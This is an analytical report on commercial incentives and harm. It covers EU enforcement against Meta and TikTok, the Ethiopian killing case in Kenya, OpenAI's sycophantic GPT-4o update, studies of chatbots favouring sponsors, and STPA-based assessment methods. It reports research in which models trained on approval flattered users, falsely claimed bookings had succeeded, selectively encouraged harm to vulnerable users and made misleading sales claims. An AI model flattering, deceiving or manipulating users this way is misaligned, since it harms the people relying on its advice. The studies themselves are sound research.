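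An official told reporters that the investigation was "addressing a business model". *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission wants TikTok to stop using viewing time as a signal and rely instead on what users say they want. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". Outsiders will find it hard to judge who is right, because the Commission keeps its testing methods secret to stop platforms from gaming them.

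TikTok may hold better evidence. Martin relays a Bloomberg report that the company used about 10% of its users as a control group, withholding from them changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. Comparing that group with other users could show how much the changes helped. The group included a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after viewing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide.

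### Scope, self-assessment or enforcement

Few of these failures result from the Act's scope. The Act lists recommender systems, advertising and data practices as possible causes of harm, and mental wellbeing as something to protect, so Meta could have examined night-time notifications under the Act as written. The scope does have a gap where several services contribute to the same harm. If a teenager closes Instagram at midnight and opens TikTok, each company can report that its own service makes little difference to her sleep.

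A larger part of the explanation is that platforms assess their own risks. Meta measured night-time use and left the results out of its published reports. A company has good reason to omit such results, because plaintiffs and regulators can quote whatever it admits, while listing its safety tools carries no such risk. An auditor can correct this only by insisting on particular measurements, and the Commission has not specified which ones an assessment of addictive design must contain.

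Meta's first four annual assessments identified scam advertisements as a risk, but the risk remained largely unchanged throughout, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). MLex's *Scam ads on Meta platforms pose systemic risk, Austrian regulatory study says* reports that a study for Austria's regulator also called these advertisements a systemic risk under the Act. Meta earns money from the advertisements it is supposed to stop. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Meta had internally projected earning about 10% of its 2024 revenue from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta called that estimate rough and overly inclusive, but even a much smaller share would give it a reason to act slowly.

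Enforcement has also been slow. The Commission opened its investigation of Meta in May 2024 and published its findings on addictive design almost 26 months later. It fined X about 17 months after its preliminary findings in that case. At that pace, a decision on Meta's design would come in December 2027, when someone who was 14 at the start of the investigation would be 17.

A court may overturn the findings. Julian Morgan argues in Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) that the Act never mentions infinite scroll or defines addictive design, so Meta could not have foreseen that it must switch off autoplay. The Commission can issue guidelines on particular risks but had published none on this one. Morgan agrees that the harm is serious and wants the Commission to write the guidelines first.

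His objection is strong against the specific changes the Commission wants but weaker against the finding on the assessment itself, because a company hardly needs guidelines to know that a diligent assessment includes its own data on the risk. The main failure therefore seems to be that companies choose what to measure and disclose, and slow enforcement lets them continue. A clear rule would leave them less choice. The KIDS Act, which the Commission proposed in September 2026, would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children.

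Morgan also points out that a focus on addiction draws attention away from data collection for advertising. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to choose videos but kept recording it to choose advertisements, Ana might sleep better, but the company would still know as much about her.

### The Ethiopian case in Kenya's High Court

Article 34 covers only risks in the EU, so it doesn't require Meta to assess what its ranking does in Ethiopia. Its effects there became an issue in a Kenyan court case after a man had died.

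Meareg Amare was a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University during the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region. In October 2021 a Facebook post identified him as Tigrayan and linked him to the Tigray People's Liberation Front, which was fighting the government. The post spread widely, and some commenters urged others to act quickly. On 3 November, three weeks after the first post, men followed him home from the university and shot him dead.

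His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Nairobi in December 2022. The other plaintiffs are the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, and Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty legal adviser who says false posts made it unsafe for him to return to Ethiopia. The plaintiffs allege that Meta's algorithms amplified hateful posts during the war. Gathimba writes that Facebook often chose milder measures instead of removing such posts, because removal could lower "meaningful social interaction", a metric it had introduced to increase engagement.

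If that is right, the incentive to keep teenagers scrolling late at night also helped spread threats during a war. Almost a year before the fighting began, a UN expert had urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for reporting dangerous posts in Ethiopia, so Meta had some warning. An assessment then could have estimated how far such posts would spread under different rankings and how many moderators understood the local languages.

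The petitioners have the harder task of establishing, after the fact, whether the ranking affected how far these particular posts spread. People might have shared them widely even in a feed that showed the newest posts first. Meta's records could show how many people saw the posts because its software recommended them and how many because a friend had shared them.

Nearly four years on, the court has not ruled on any of this. Meta argued that the case belonged in the United States, but the High Court accepted it because Facebook had a content review centre in Nairobi when the petitioners filed it. The court was due to hear Meta's objections to new evidence on 12 November 2026, five years after the killing.

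## The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025: training on user approval

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it praised users and agreed with them far too readily. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked, so the company's interest in pleasing them could affect the answers directly. OpenAI's tests missed the flattery, even though any tester could have seen it by reading the answers. Data labellers' low pay, by contrast, leaves almost no trace in a model's answers.

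### From training to rollback

OpenAI published a short explanation of the failure, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

OpenAI updates a model by training it on examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, safe and popular with users, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

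OpenAI's tests on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't name sycophancy, and some worried more about its tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but its release checks included no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. OpenAI weighed the good results against a few experts' unease and launched the update.

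OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In the meantime, the model endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, which ChatGPT supplied.

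OpenAI then promised to block a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the trial results looked good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release and to announce even subtle updates.

### How approval can reward flattery

Suppose a user asks ChatGPT whether to quit a job and sell home-made candles. A frank answer points out that the user's savings would run out in four months. A flattering one calls the plan brave and adds a few useful tips. The main reward signal gives the frank answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.7. Of the users who see them, 60% would give the frank answer a thumbs-up and 90% the flattering one. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. (The figures are invented, and real training combines more signals.)

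| Weight of the thumbs-up signal | Reward for the frank answer | Reward for the flattering answer | Training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 | Frank |
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.74 | Frank |
| 30% | 0.74 | 0.76 | Flattering |

A modest change in the weights reverses the result, and training repeats the comparison over many prompts. A thumbs-up is a reasonable proxy for a good answer when the user can check the answer at once, as with a line of code. It works poorly for advice about quitting a job, because the user rates the advice within seconds and may learn only months later whether it was right. OpenAI similarly said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

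The trial with users could hardly have corrected this, because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. OpenAI judged the trial by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If training has pushed a model towards answers people approve of, the model will do well in a trial that measures approval. The hospital software had passed its accuracy tests for the same reason.

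### Experiments with simulated users

About five months earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) had published a warning, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models simulating users. The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, risky decisions and politics.

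Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the booking task, the tool failed and users gave bad ratings when they heard about the failure. The trained model told users the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic. The team therefore repeated the conversations about personal problems with only 2% of users rewarding harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these vulnerable users from background information and encouraged behaviour such as drug use, while giving everyone else sensible advice. A tester who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

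Scores on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change after the training, even when all the users had rewarded bad behaviour. When only 2% had done so, the scores were no different from the original model's. Adding standard safety examples, which made up to 75% of the training data in some runs, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Another method used a second model to remove conversations it classified as harmful before training. In the booking task this stopped the false confirmations, but the trained model learned to steer people away from booking instead.

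Real users are less predictable than simulated ones. The team had also described the vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easier to recognise, but the results held when the team changed those descriptions. A larger model, with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful after such training. Companies combine approval with other signals, as OpenAI did, so the experiments can't show how often this happens in commercial products. But they show that OpenAI could have foreseen the general problem, and the company has said it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time.

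### Training models to win customers and votes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to succeed in a market. In the sales task, a model wrote competing pitches for a real product listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o-mini with different life stories, commented on the pitches and chose between them. The training made winning pitches more likely and, in the version shown below, also taught the model to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou did the same with campaign statements and with social media posts about news stories. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for misleading or false claims.

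| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | Misleading or false before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

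The models had instructions to stay truthful, yet false or misleading content rose in five of the six cases. The strongest result is for Qwen's social media posts, where the number with false claims rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and three runs of the check gave almost the same figures. The result for Llama's sales pitches is much weaker. The rise from 2.28% to 2.60% is about three more misleading pitches, within the variation between repeated checks of the untrained model. In the sixth case, Llama's social media posts became more accurate while winning more contests.

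The simulated audience also affected the results. El and Zou repeated the experiment with customers and voters described only by facts such as age and income. Misleading sales claims and populist campaign language rose again, but false claims in campaign statements did not change on average.

People preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), which almost exactly matches the gain in the simulation. This supports the sales figures but doesn't show that people chose these descriptions because of their false claims. Real customers can return a product that turns out not to be made of silicone and leave a bad review, whereas the simulated customers never found out that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

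El and Zou also tried to train a commercial OpenAI model through the company's own service. OpenAI rejected the training job that used election content, but they found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Sycophancy tests and recent models

A simple way to test for sycophancy is to ask a model the same factual questions twice, once plainly and once after the user has suggested a wrong answer. If the model answers 800 questions correctly at first and switches to the user's wrong answer on 120 of them, its sycophancy rate is 15%. To test for empty praise, a tester can submit the same poem once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's, then compare the model's assessments.

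OpenAI has since added tests for related problems. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced baseline evaluations for emotional reliance and mental health. The company had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported that an update reduced undesirable responses by 65% to 80%. Those figures are a useful measure of how well the answers meet OpenAI's own standard, but they don't establish whether the people who received them were better off.

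Newer models still have trouble with sycophancy. Gubailovsky's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford study that tracked known weaknesses of language models over several years. Nearly half of these weaknesses had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. Three weaknesses had grown worse, including the tendency to agree with users.

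In September 2026 some ChatGPT users complained that it flattered them as much as ever, but a journalist's five informal tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* suggested otherwise. Five tests are few, and memory could also explain why the results differed from the complaints. OpenAI had found that stored information about a user sometimes made sycophancy worse, and a short test may not include months of earlier conversations. In October OpenAI was still working on the problem, with more emphasis on getting ChatGPT to contradict users when they are wrong, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*.

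### Did competition for users cause the flattery?

OpenAI could check fairly directly whether the thumbs-up signal caused the flattery by training two copies of the model, one with the signal and one without, and giving both the same sycophancy test. Its published explanation was an early assessment and did not include this comparison.

A sycophancy test can't show why OpenAI added the signal, because the model's answers would be the same whatever the motive. The company may have feared losing users to a competitor, but approval data are also free and can help engineers find mistakes. OpenAI said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. To tell the motives apart, an investigator would need internal records of what managers expected to gain, or a comparison of developers that make money in different ways. *Moloch's Bargain* doesn't settle this either, since a monopolist that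 trained a model to please the same audience might get the same results.

The reversal is evidence that commercial incentives can also work against flattery. A chatbot that calls every idea brilliant is useless to someone who needs to know whether an idea will work, and it embarrasses the company that makes it. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before any regulator could have forced it to, and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight in training. The company didn't report whether anyone had stopped using ChatGPT because of the flattery.

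But this correction depended on people noticing the problem. The April update was so effusive that users objected in public. A problem with the model that Williams and colleagues trained would probably be harder for users to notice, because it treated 98% of them well. Users may also enjoy slightly too much agreement, and the people in OpenAI's trial seemed to like even the version it later withdrew. Companies therefore have a stronger commercial reason to remove obvious flattery than to remove flattery that people enjoy without recognising it.

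A sycophancy test also gives limited warning of what the next update might do. A developer that tested the filtered booking model only for false confirmations would have passed it, even though it was steering customers away from booking. A developer could also check whether people who get more agreeable answers use the product more over the following months. If they do, the company will have a reason to make the model more agreeable with each update, however well the current one scores on the test. OpenAI already records usage in its trials, but a trial that lasts days or weeks is too short to show this.

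### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives OpenAI a second reason to care how long people use ChatGPT and what they talk about. OpenAI launched ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. OpenAI says the ads now run in 89 countries and that it has more than 1.2 billion weekly users (*ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*). The marketing company SE Ranking tested 50,000 prompts and found ads on roughly a quarter of commercial queries (Kitson, *ChatGPT shows adverts for a quarter of commercial search queries*, 2026).

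Advertising income is still small for a service of this size. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that in late August advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, or less than a dollar per weekly user. OpenAI says this money helps keep a free version available. But advertisers may want better results. Rijo (2026) calculates in *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* that a click in ChatGPT would have to cost about $0.26 to give advertisers the same return as Google. The one account whose price he knew had paid $1.72 a click. If that is typical, OpenAI will have to charge less or make its advertisements more persuasive.

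OpenAI says that advertisements don't influence ChatGPT's answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) reports that, as of May, labelled advertisements could appear below the answers on the free version and the cheap Go plan, but not on more expensive plans. A separate language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants and picks candidate advertisements (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026), and an auction follows (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026).

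This separation makes it harder for an advertiser to buy a favourable sentence in an answer. *Ads Inside AI Assistants* (2026), by the marketing firm KampaignLab, reports that 88% of advertisers did not appear as a source in the answer beside their advertisement. That is consistent with OpenAI's claim, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. OpenAI also changed its advertising rules four times between March and August, when it allowed some health and finance advertisements (Southern, *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*, 2026).

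### Tests of sponsored answers

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what could happen without that separation. They told each of 23 models that it was a booking assistant for a company with sponsorship deals and encouraged it, without strictly ordering it, to favour the sponsors. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and 18 models chose the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much. Grok 4.1 Fast chose it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who seemed well off and 48.6% of users who seemed poorer, so a test with only one kind of user would give a misleading figure.

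Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated much of this with 12 models, including ten open models that Wu and colleagues had not tested. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time, but only 1.0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Asking for a table takes very little effort, but a user has to suspect a problem first. It also might not help someone in financial distress. When such users asked for advice, the open models promoted payday lenders in 95.8% of trials.

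Such a test can also easily go wrong. In its first attempt, the team set too low a limit on the length of the judging model's output, which made the rate of sponsored recommendations look like 4.7%. The team noticed the error only because the figure was far below the published results.

Both studies instructed models to favour sponsors, which OpenAI says it doesn't do in ChatGPT, and measured only what the models recommended. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 frequent e-book readers each choose an e-book to receive. The researchers had secretly chosen a fifth of the books at random to be sponsored, so people choosing blindly would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

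| How people found a book | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in identifying promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

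Placing sponsored books first made little difference, but persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who chose a sponsored book. The labels reduced that share only slightly, and the reduction could be due to chance. People rated the chatbots more highly than the search engine, so the persuasive chatbots would have scored well on a satisfaction survey. The stakes were low, since each person could swap the book for only $1, and people might be more careful when choosing a flight or a loan.

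The advertisements below ChatGPT's answers are closer to placement than to persuasion. In September, OpenAI announced a format closer to persuasion in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click on an advertisement can talk to an agent that the advertiser sponsors. They should know whose agent it is, but the experiment suggests that knowing this may not protect them much.

Current evaluations of advertising in chatbots mostly examine other questions. OpenAI is developing pilots with two outside companies to check whether conversations are suitable for advertisers' brands, according to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026). *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees the advertisements. In the benchmark *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compare answers containing advertisements and judge, among other things, which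 seems less manipulative. This relies on people recognising manipulation, which most of the book buyers failed to do. General tests of ability may not help much either, since *Ads that Talk Back* (2024) found that telling a chatbot to serve advertisements lowered its scores on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

An outsider could test OpenAI's claim by asking free accounts and ad-free paid accounts the same shopping questions, then checking whether the free answers favour advertisers. The comparison would have to allow for any differences between the models on each plan. It would also miss the influence of advertising if OpenAI began training its models on which conversations led to ad clicks and used those models on every plan, because free and paid users would then get the same altered answers.

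## Proposals to assess the institution together with the system

An outsider who wants to know whether advertising has influenced ChatGPT's next model needs to see OpenAI's training plans as well as the model's answers. Several methods assess the company that builds or uses a system, the company's contracts, and the system's effects after release, along with the system itself. Some lead to a list of possible harms, others to a measurement, a public score or a legal duty.

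Most existing measures assess the model or its output rather than the institution that uses them. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical principles from 257 computing papers. Of these, 57.3% assessed the model and 42.6% its output, with some counted under both. Only 25.4% assessed how people interact with the output. The few that covered a whole system mostly added up its energy use or emissions, and none measured effects on the wider economy, culture or political life. None of the papers traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. The search ended in August 2023 and covered only computing research, so it would have missed work from other fields, such as an economist's wage survey.

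Safety benchmarks have a similar gap. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks the designers defined in advance. Only 34% stated which risks they left out.

### Safety as a problem of control

In the early 2000s the safety engineer Nancy Leveson proposed that accidents in complex systems often come from inadequate control, and that no part has to break. Two aircraft in perfect condition can collide if an air traffic controller has the wrong idea of where one of them is. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a way of looking for such problems in advance. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) divides it into four steps:

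1. Define the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw who controls whom, and what information comes back to each controller.
3. Find the control actions that could create a hazard.
4. Write scenarios that explain why someone might take those actions.

A loss is harm to anything stakeholders value, such as a life, money or a reputation. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside the system are bad enough. At a nuclear power plant, the release of radioactive material is a hazard. Engineers can control the release but not the wind, which also affects whether anyone dies.

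### A labelling contract, step by step

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays a contractor to label violent text. The analyst starts by listing three losses: psychological injury to workers, pay below a living wage, and unreliable labels. One hazard is that workers read more violent text than they can cope with. Another is that a worker's pay, averaged over all hours worked, falls below the living wage.

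The analyst then draws the control structure, shown here as a table.

| Controller | Controls | Control actions | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Contractor | Price, volume, deadline, instructions | Finished labels, error rates, invoices |
| Contractor | Worker | Wage, quota, shifts, transfer to other tasks | Output, accuracy, sick days, complaints |
| Labour inspector | Contractor | Orders, fines | Visits, wage records |

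The developer decides how much violent text the workers get each week but receives no information about them. The inspector can see how the workers are doing but has no control over the developer, which may be in another country. Kenya's courts have spent years on this problem in the cases against Meta.

In the third step, the analyst considers what would happen if each control action were missing, wrong, badly timed, too long, or too short. For example, the developer might double its order without moving the deadline. The contractor might fail to transfer a distressed worker, or might stop paying for counselling on the day the contract ends. The inspector might arrive after the project is over.

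The fourth step explains how sensible people could come to do these things. Suppose 20 workers each label 100 passages a day with 96% accuracy, for a total of 10,000 passages in a five-day week. The developer sees good labels arriving on time and doubles the order. Hiring takes weeks, so the contractor raises the quota to 200 a day. Accuracy stays at 96% because the workers skip their breaks. They don't complain because the contractor renews contracts based on performance. The inspector checks the wage records and finds them in order. Each worker now reads twice as much violent text, while the developer's figures look as good as before.

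The analyst derives a requirement from this scenario. For example, before increasing an order, the developer must obtain figures on quotas, hours, pay and sick leave, at least some of them from a source other than the contractor. STPA can thus trace a harm to the arrangement behind it before the harm occurs, but it doesn't measure how many workers are ill or underpaid.

### Who chooses the losses

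The result depends on which losses the analyst lists in the first step. If the analyst lists only unreliable labels, doubling the order counts as harmless as long as accuracy stays at 96%, and the missing information about workers' health matters only if tired workers make mistakes.

The *STPA Handbook* lets analysts include any loss that any stakeholder finds unacceptable, and tells them to record the losses they exclude. But it also says that management, regulators or customers may define the list of losses, and these groups don't include workers such as data labellers in Nairobi.

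An early application to AI shows how this can happen without bad intentions. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, analysed systems that generate images from text. They held workshops with 15 artists and interviewed eight people who developed or evaluated such systems. The team used what these people valued to derive six losses: creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. The analysis of training data started with existing datasets and left out how they were obtained. The team knew that artists worried about their livelihoods and about the use of their work as training data, but did not include lost income among the six losses.

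Competition is also awkward to draw as a control structure. The developer in the example may pay little because its rivals do, and nobody controls the going rate. The handbook recommends drawing the system's boundary around the parts its designers can influence, which would leave the market outside. An analyst can get around this by adding a regulator above all the developers. The diagram then shows that the regulator has no control action for setting a minimum rate in labelling contracts.

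### What STPA has found in AI systems

The study of image generators found problems that a test of the model would miss. For example, the team responsible for ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the necessary filters. A filter for non-English text might also remove new English words used by particular social groups, so that the model would later serve those groups badly. After the interviews and workshops, the lead researcher needed 10 to 12 hours for each part of the process.

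Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, extended the work to a warning system for sepsis in premature babies and an automated insulin pump. In every case they found missing feedback between teams. For instance, model developers often use a dataset that other people assembled earlier and have no way to tell those people about problems. They also found that an AI system's place in the diagram can change. The sepsis warning advises doctors, but if a hospital requires doctors to follow it, the software in effect controls them. The team chose cases where it could work closely with developers, which an outsider investigating an uncooperative company couldn't do. For the insulin pump, the lead researcher met two developers every month for eight months.

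Use of the method has grown since then. *E-LENS* (2025) applies it to AI ethics and gives loss of fairness as an example of a loss. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats staff training and government regulation as controllers alongside software. Two other papers address the possible loss of human control over advanced AI. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) cites a study in which STPA identified causes that a less structured analysis may miss. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives requirements, including that safeguards be at least as strong as the deployed model's actual capabilities require. Analysts could use the same steps to study labour conditions, but they would have to choose those conditions as the subject.

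The application closest to structural harm concerns welfare benefits. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies Avola, a program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, and the city lists it in a public register of algorithms. The research team asked two city officials, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman's office and two people from civil society organisations to correct and extend a map of the system, then did the rest of the analysis itself.

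According to the register, a caseworker always makes the final decision. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register does not describe the conditions in which caseworkers decide. They may be short of time, and may have to justify any disagreement with the program in writing. The register also states that the city has assessed the program's effects on fundamental rights, but it does not give the results. When the team obtained the assessment, it found that the city kept no error figures, because errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". If staff also handle complaints one at a time, nobody may notice that 50 people have complained about the same faulty rule.

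These scenarios are hypothetical. The team found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights, but it found that the city would have trouble knowing whether a violation had occurred.

The ombudsman's researchers had doubts about the exercise itself. One noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said their work started from the human interest, which was a completely different way of thinking. They have a point, because a diagram can show that there is nowhere to send a complaint but not what it is like to lose the rent money while waiting for an answer. Including people's accounts of such experiences in an assessment will also make it easier to decide which losses belong on the list.

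*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) presents a tool that makes the tedious third step easier. A language model fills in every combination of controller, action and type of error, and an engineer judges the results. The engineer still has to describe the system, which requires access to it, and if the description omits the workers, the analysis probably will too.

### From a company's commitments to a list of harms

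*Structural transparency of societal AI alignment through Institutional Logics* (Sarkar and Faik, 2026) proposes starting from the reasons an organisation gives for its decisions. An institutional logic is a shared idea of what counts as sensible and legitimate. For example, a manager following a market logic can justify hiring cheap labellers by the money saved, but one following a professional logic would have to show that the labellers met the standards of their trade.

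The method has five parts. The analyst first identifies the dominant logics from documents, interviews or counts of phrases such as "return on investment". The analyst then checks whether a secondary commitment, such as ethics, guides decisions or is merely stated. Sarkar and Faik suggest three signs that the commitment is real: it lasts, it shapes core practices, and the organisation has a way to resolve conflicts between it and the dominant logic. The third part covers how the system might change the field that adopts it, and the fourth covers how the organisation responds to outside pressure.

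The last part uses a table to match the logics to possible harms. A corporate logic, for example, carries risks of corporate surveillance and of putting shareholders first, which the table links to privacy violations, inequality and insecure work. The analyst then reads contracts and policies to judge which of these "candidate" harms are likely in the case being studied.

The output is therefore a list of plausible harms, without an estimate of how common or serious each one is. Nearly every commercial developer follows a market or corporate logic, so nearly every list will include insecure work. Assessors would start with the same list for a developer whose contractors pay workers $2 an hour as for one whose contractors pay $5, and could distinguish the two only by examining the contracts.

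Sarkar and Faik have so far applied the method only to an invented case. A university buys an AI tutor from an outside company and publicly describes it as a complement to human tutors, while internal plans mention savings on graduate students' labour. They conclude that insecure work for graduate students and disputes over the use of their past answers remain as harms. This is sensible, but the student association in the story had already raised both problems. They also classify the university's professional commitment as real, partly because the contract is long-term, but a university that cared mainly about the savings could also sign a long contract. Researchers who disagree on such a judgement will produce different lists of harms, so a trial should check whether two analysts reach the same result.

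The check on secondary commitments may be more useful than the list. For example, to check whether OpenAI kept the promise it made after the flattering update, an investigator could look for a launch that the company delayed because of a model's personality despite good trial results.

A simpler proposal is to examine the organisation that uses a system. Terren (2025), in *Beyond Safe Models*, recommends assessing the organisation's incentives, readiness to manage risks, accountability, and ability to notice new problems. Terren points out that the EU's AI Act puts a multinational with its own lawyers and auditors in the same risk class as a small recruitment platform that uses an off-the-shelf tool. Terren doesn't explain how to score any of the four features, and nobody appears to have tried the proposal as a formal test.

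### Measuring effects after release

None of these analyses can establish that a harm has occurred, because that requires observing people using the system. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a system's immediate outputs (first-order effects) from the longer-term results of using it (second-order) and broader changes in society (third-order). Benchmarks measure only first-order effects. For the other two, the paper recommends methods such as field testing, in which evaluators study a system in regular use.

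Evaluators would begin by agreeing with the people affected on what the problem is, what should improve, and what would probably have happened without the system. In an invented example, the university with the AI tutor introduces it in 20 of its 40 large courses, chosen at random. A year later, the university pays for 70 hours of human tutoring in each course with the AI tutor and 95 hours in each of the others. The AI tutor has therefore replaced about 25 hours of paid work per course, which a test of its answers could not show.

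The comparison fails if the university responds to the tutor by cutting the tutoring budget everywhere. Both groups then fall to 70 hours, so the measured effect is zero. As with the ten contractors, the evaluator needs a larger unit and could compare universities that adopted the tutor in different years. This takes longer, and the graduate students who lost work may have left by the time the study ends.

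Field data can also make benchmark results more informative. Yu and colleagues show that combining failure rates with how often the relevant situations arise in real use can reveal large differences in risk between systems with similar scores. If two chatbots both mishandle 2% of dangerous requests, but such requests come up in one of every 10,000 conversations on the first and one of every 1,000 on the second, a million conversations on each will include about two failures on the first and 20 on the second. Only the companies know how often users make such requests.

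*Reality Check* is a position paper and does not report a trial of the full programme. But several studies, including the browser experiments on Google Search and the hospital audit, already do much of what the paper describes. So the method works, at least where researchers can get data and find a comparison group.

An essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute argues that risk assessment should begin with a harm and work back to its causes. Its example is Hurricane Katrina, which killed nearly 1,400 people. The authorities responded to the broken levee with a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the deaths. Similarly, every company in an AI supply chain may reduce the hazards in its own component without making the harm less common.

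The essay recommends that policymakers first map the technical and organisational causes of a harm, and that outsiders with relevant knowledge take part in the decisions. It also recommends that organisations using AI assess their own uses of it rather than "systemic risks". The hospital could have discovered the bias in its own programme this way, but an employer assessing only its own hiring would not see that every other employer had rejected the same applicant. Somebody else, presumably a regulator, would have to address harms that appear only when many uses are combined.

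### Due diligence in the supply chain

The essay also mentions a toolkit for human rights due diligence across the technology industry. In this kind of due diligence, a company looks for abuses in its own operations and among its suppliers, tries to prevent or end them, and checks whether its measures worked. The approach comes from industries such as clothing and mining, where a brand's worst effects often occur at suppliers several contracts removed from it.

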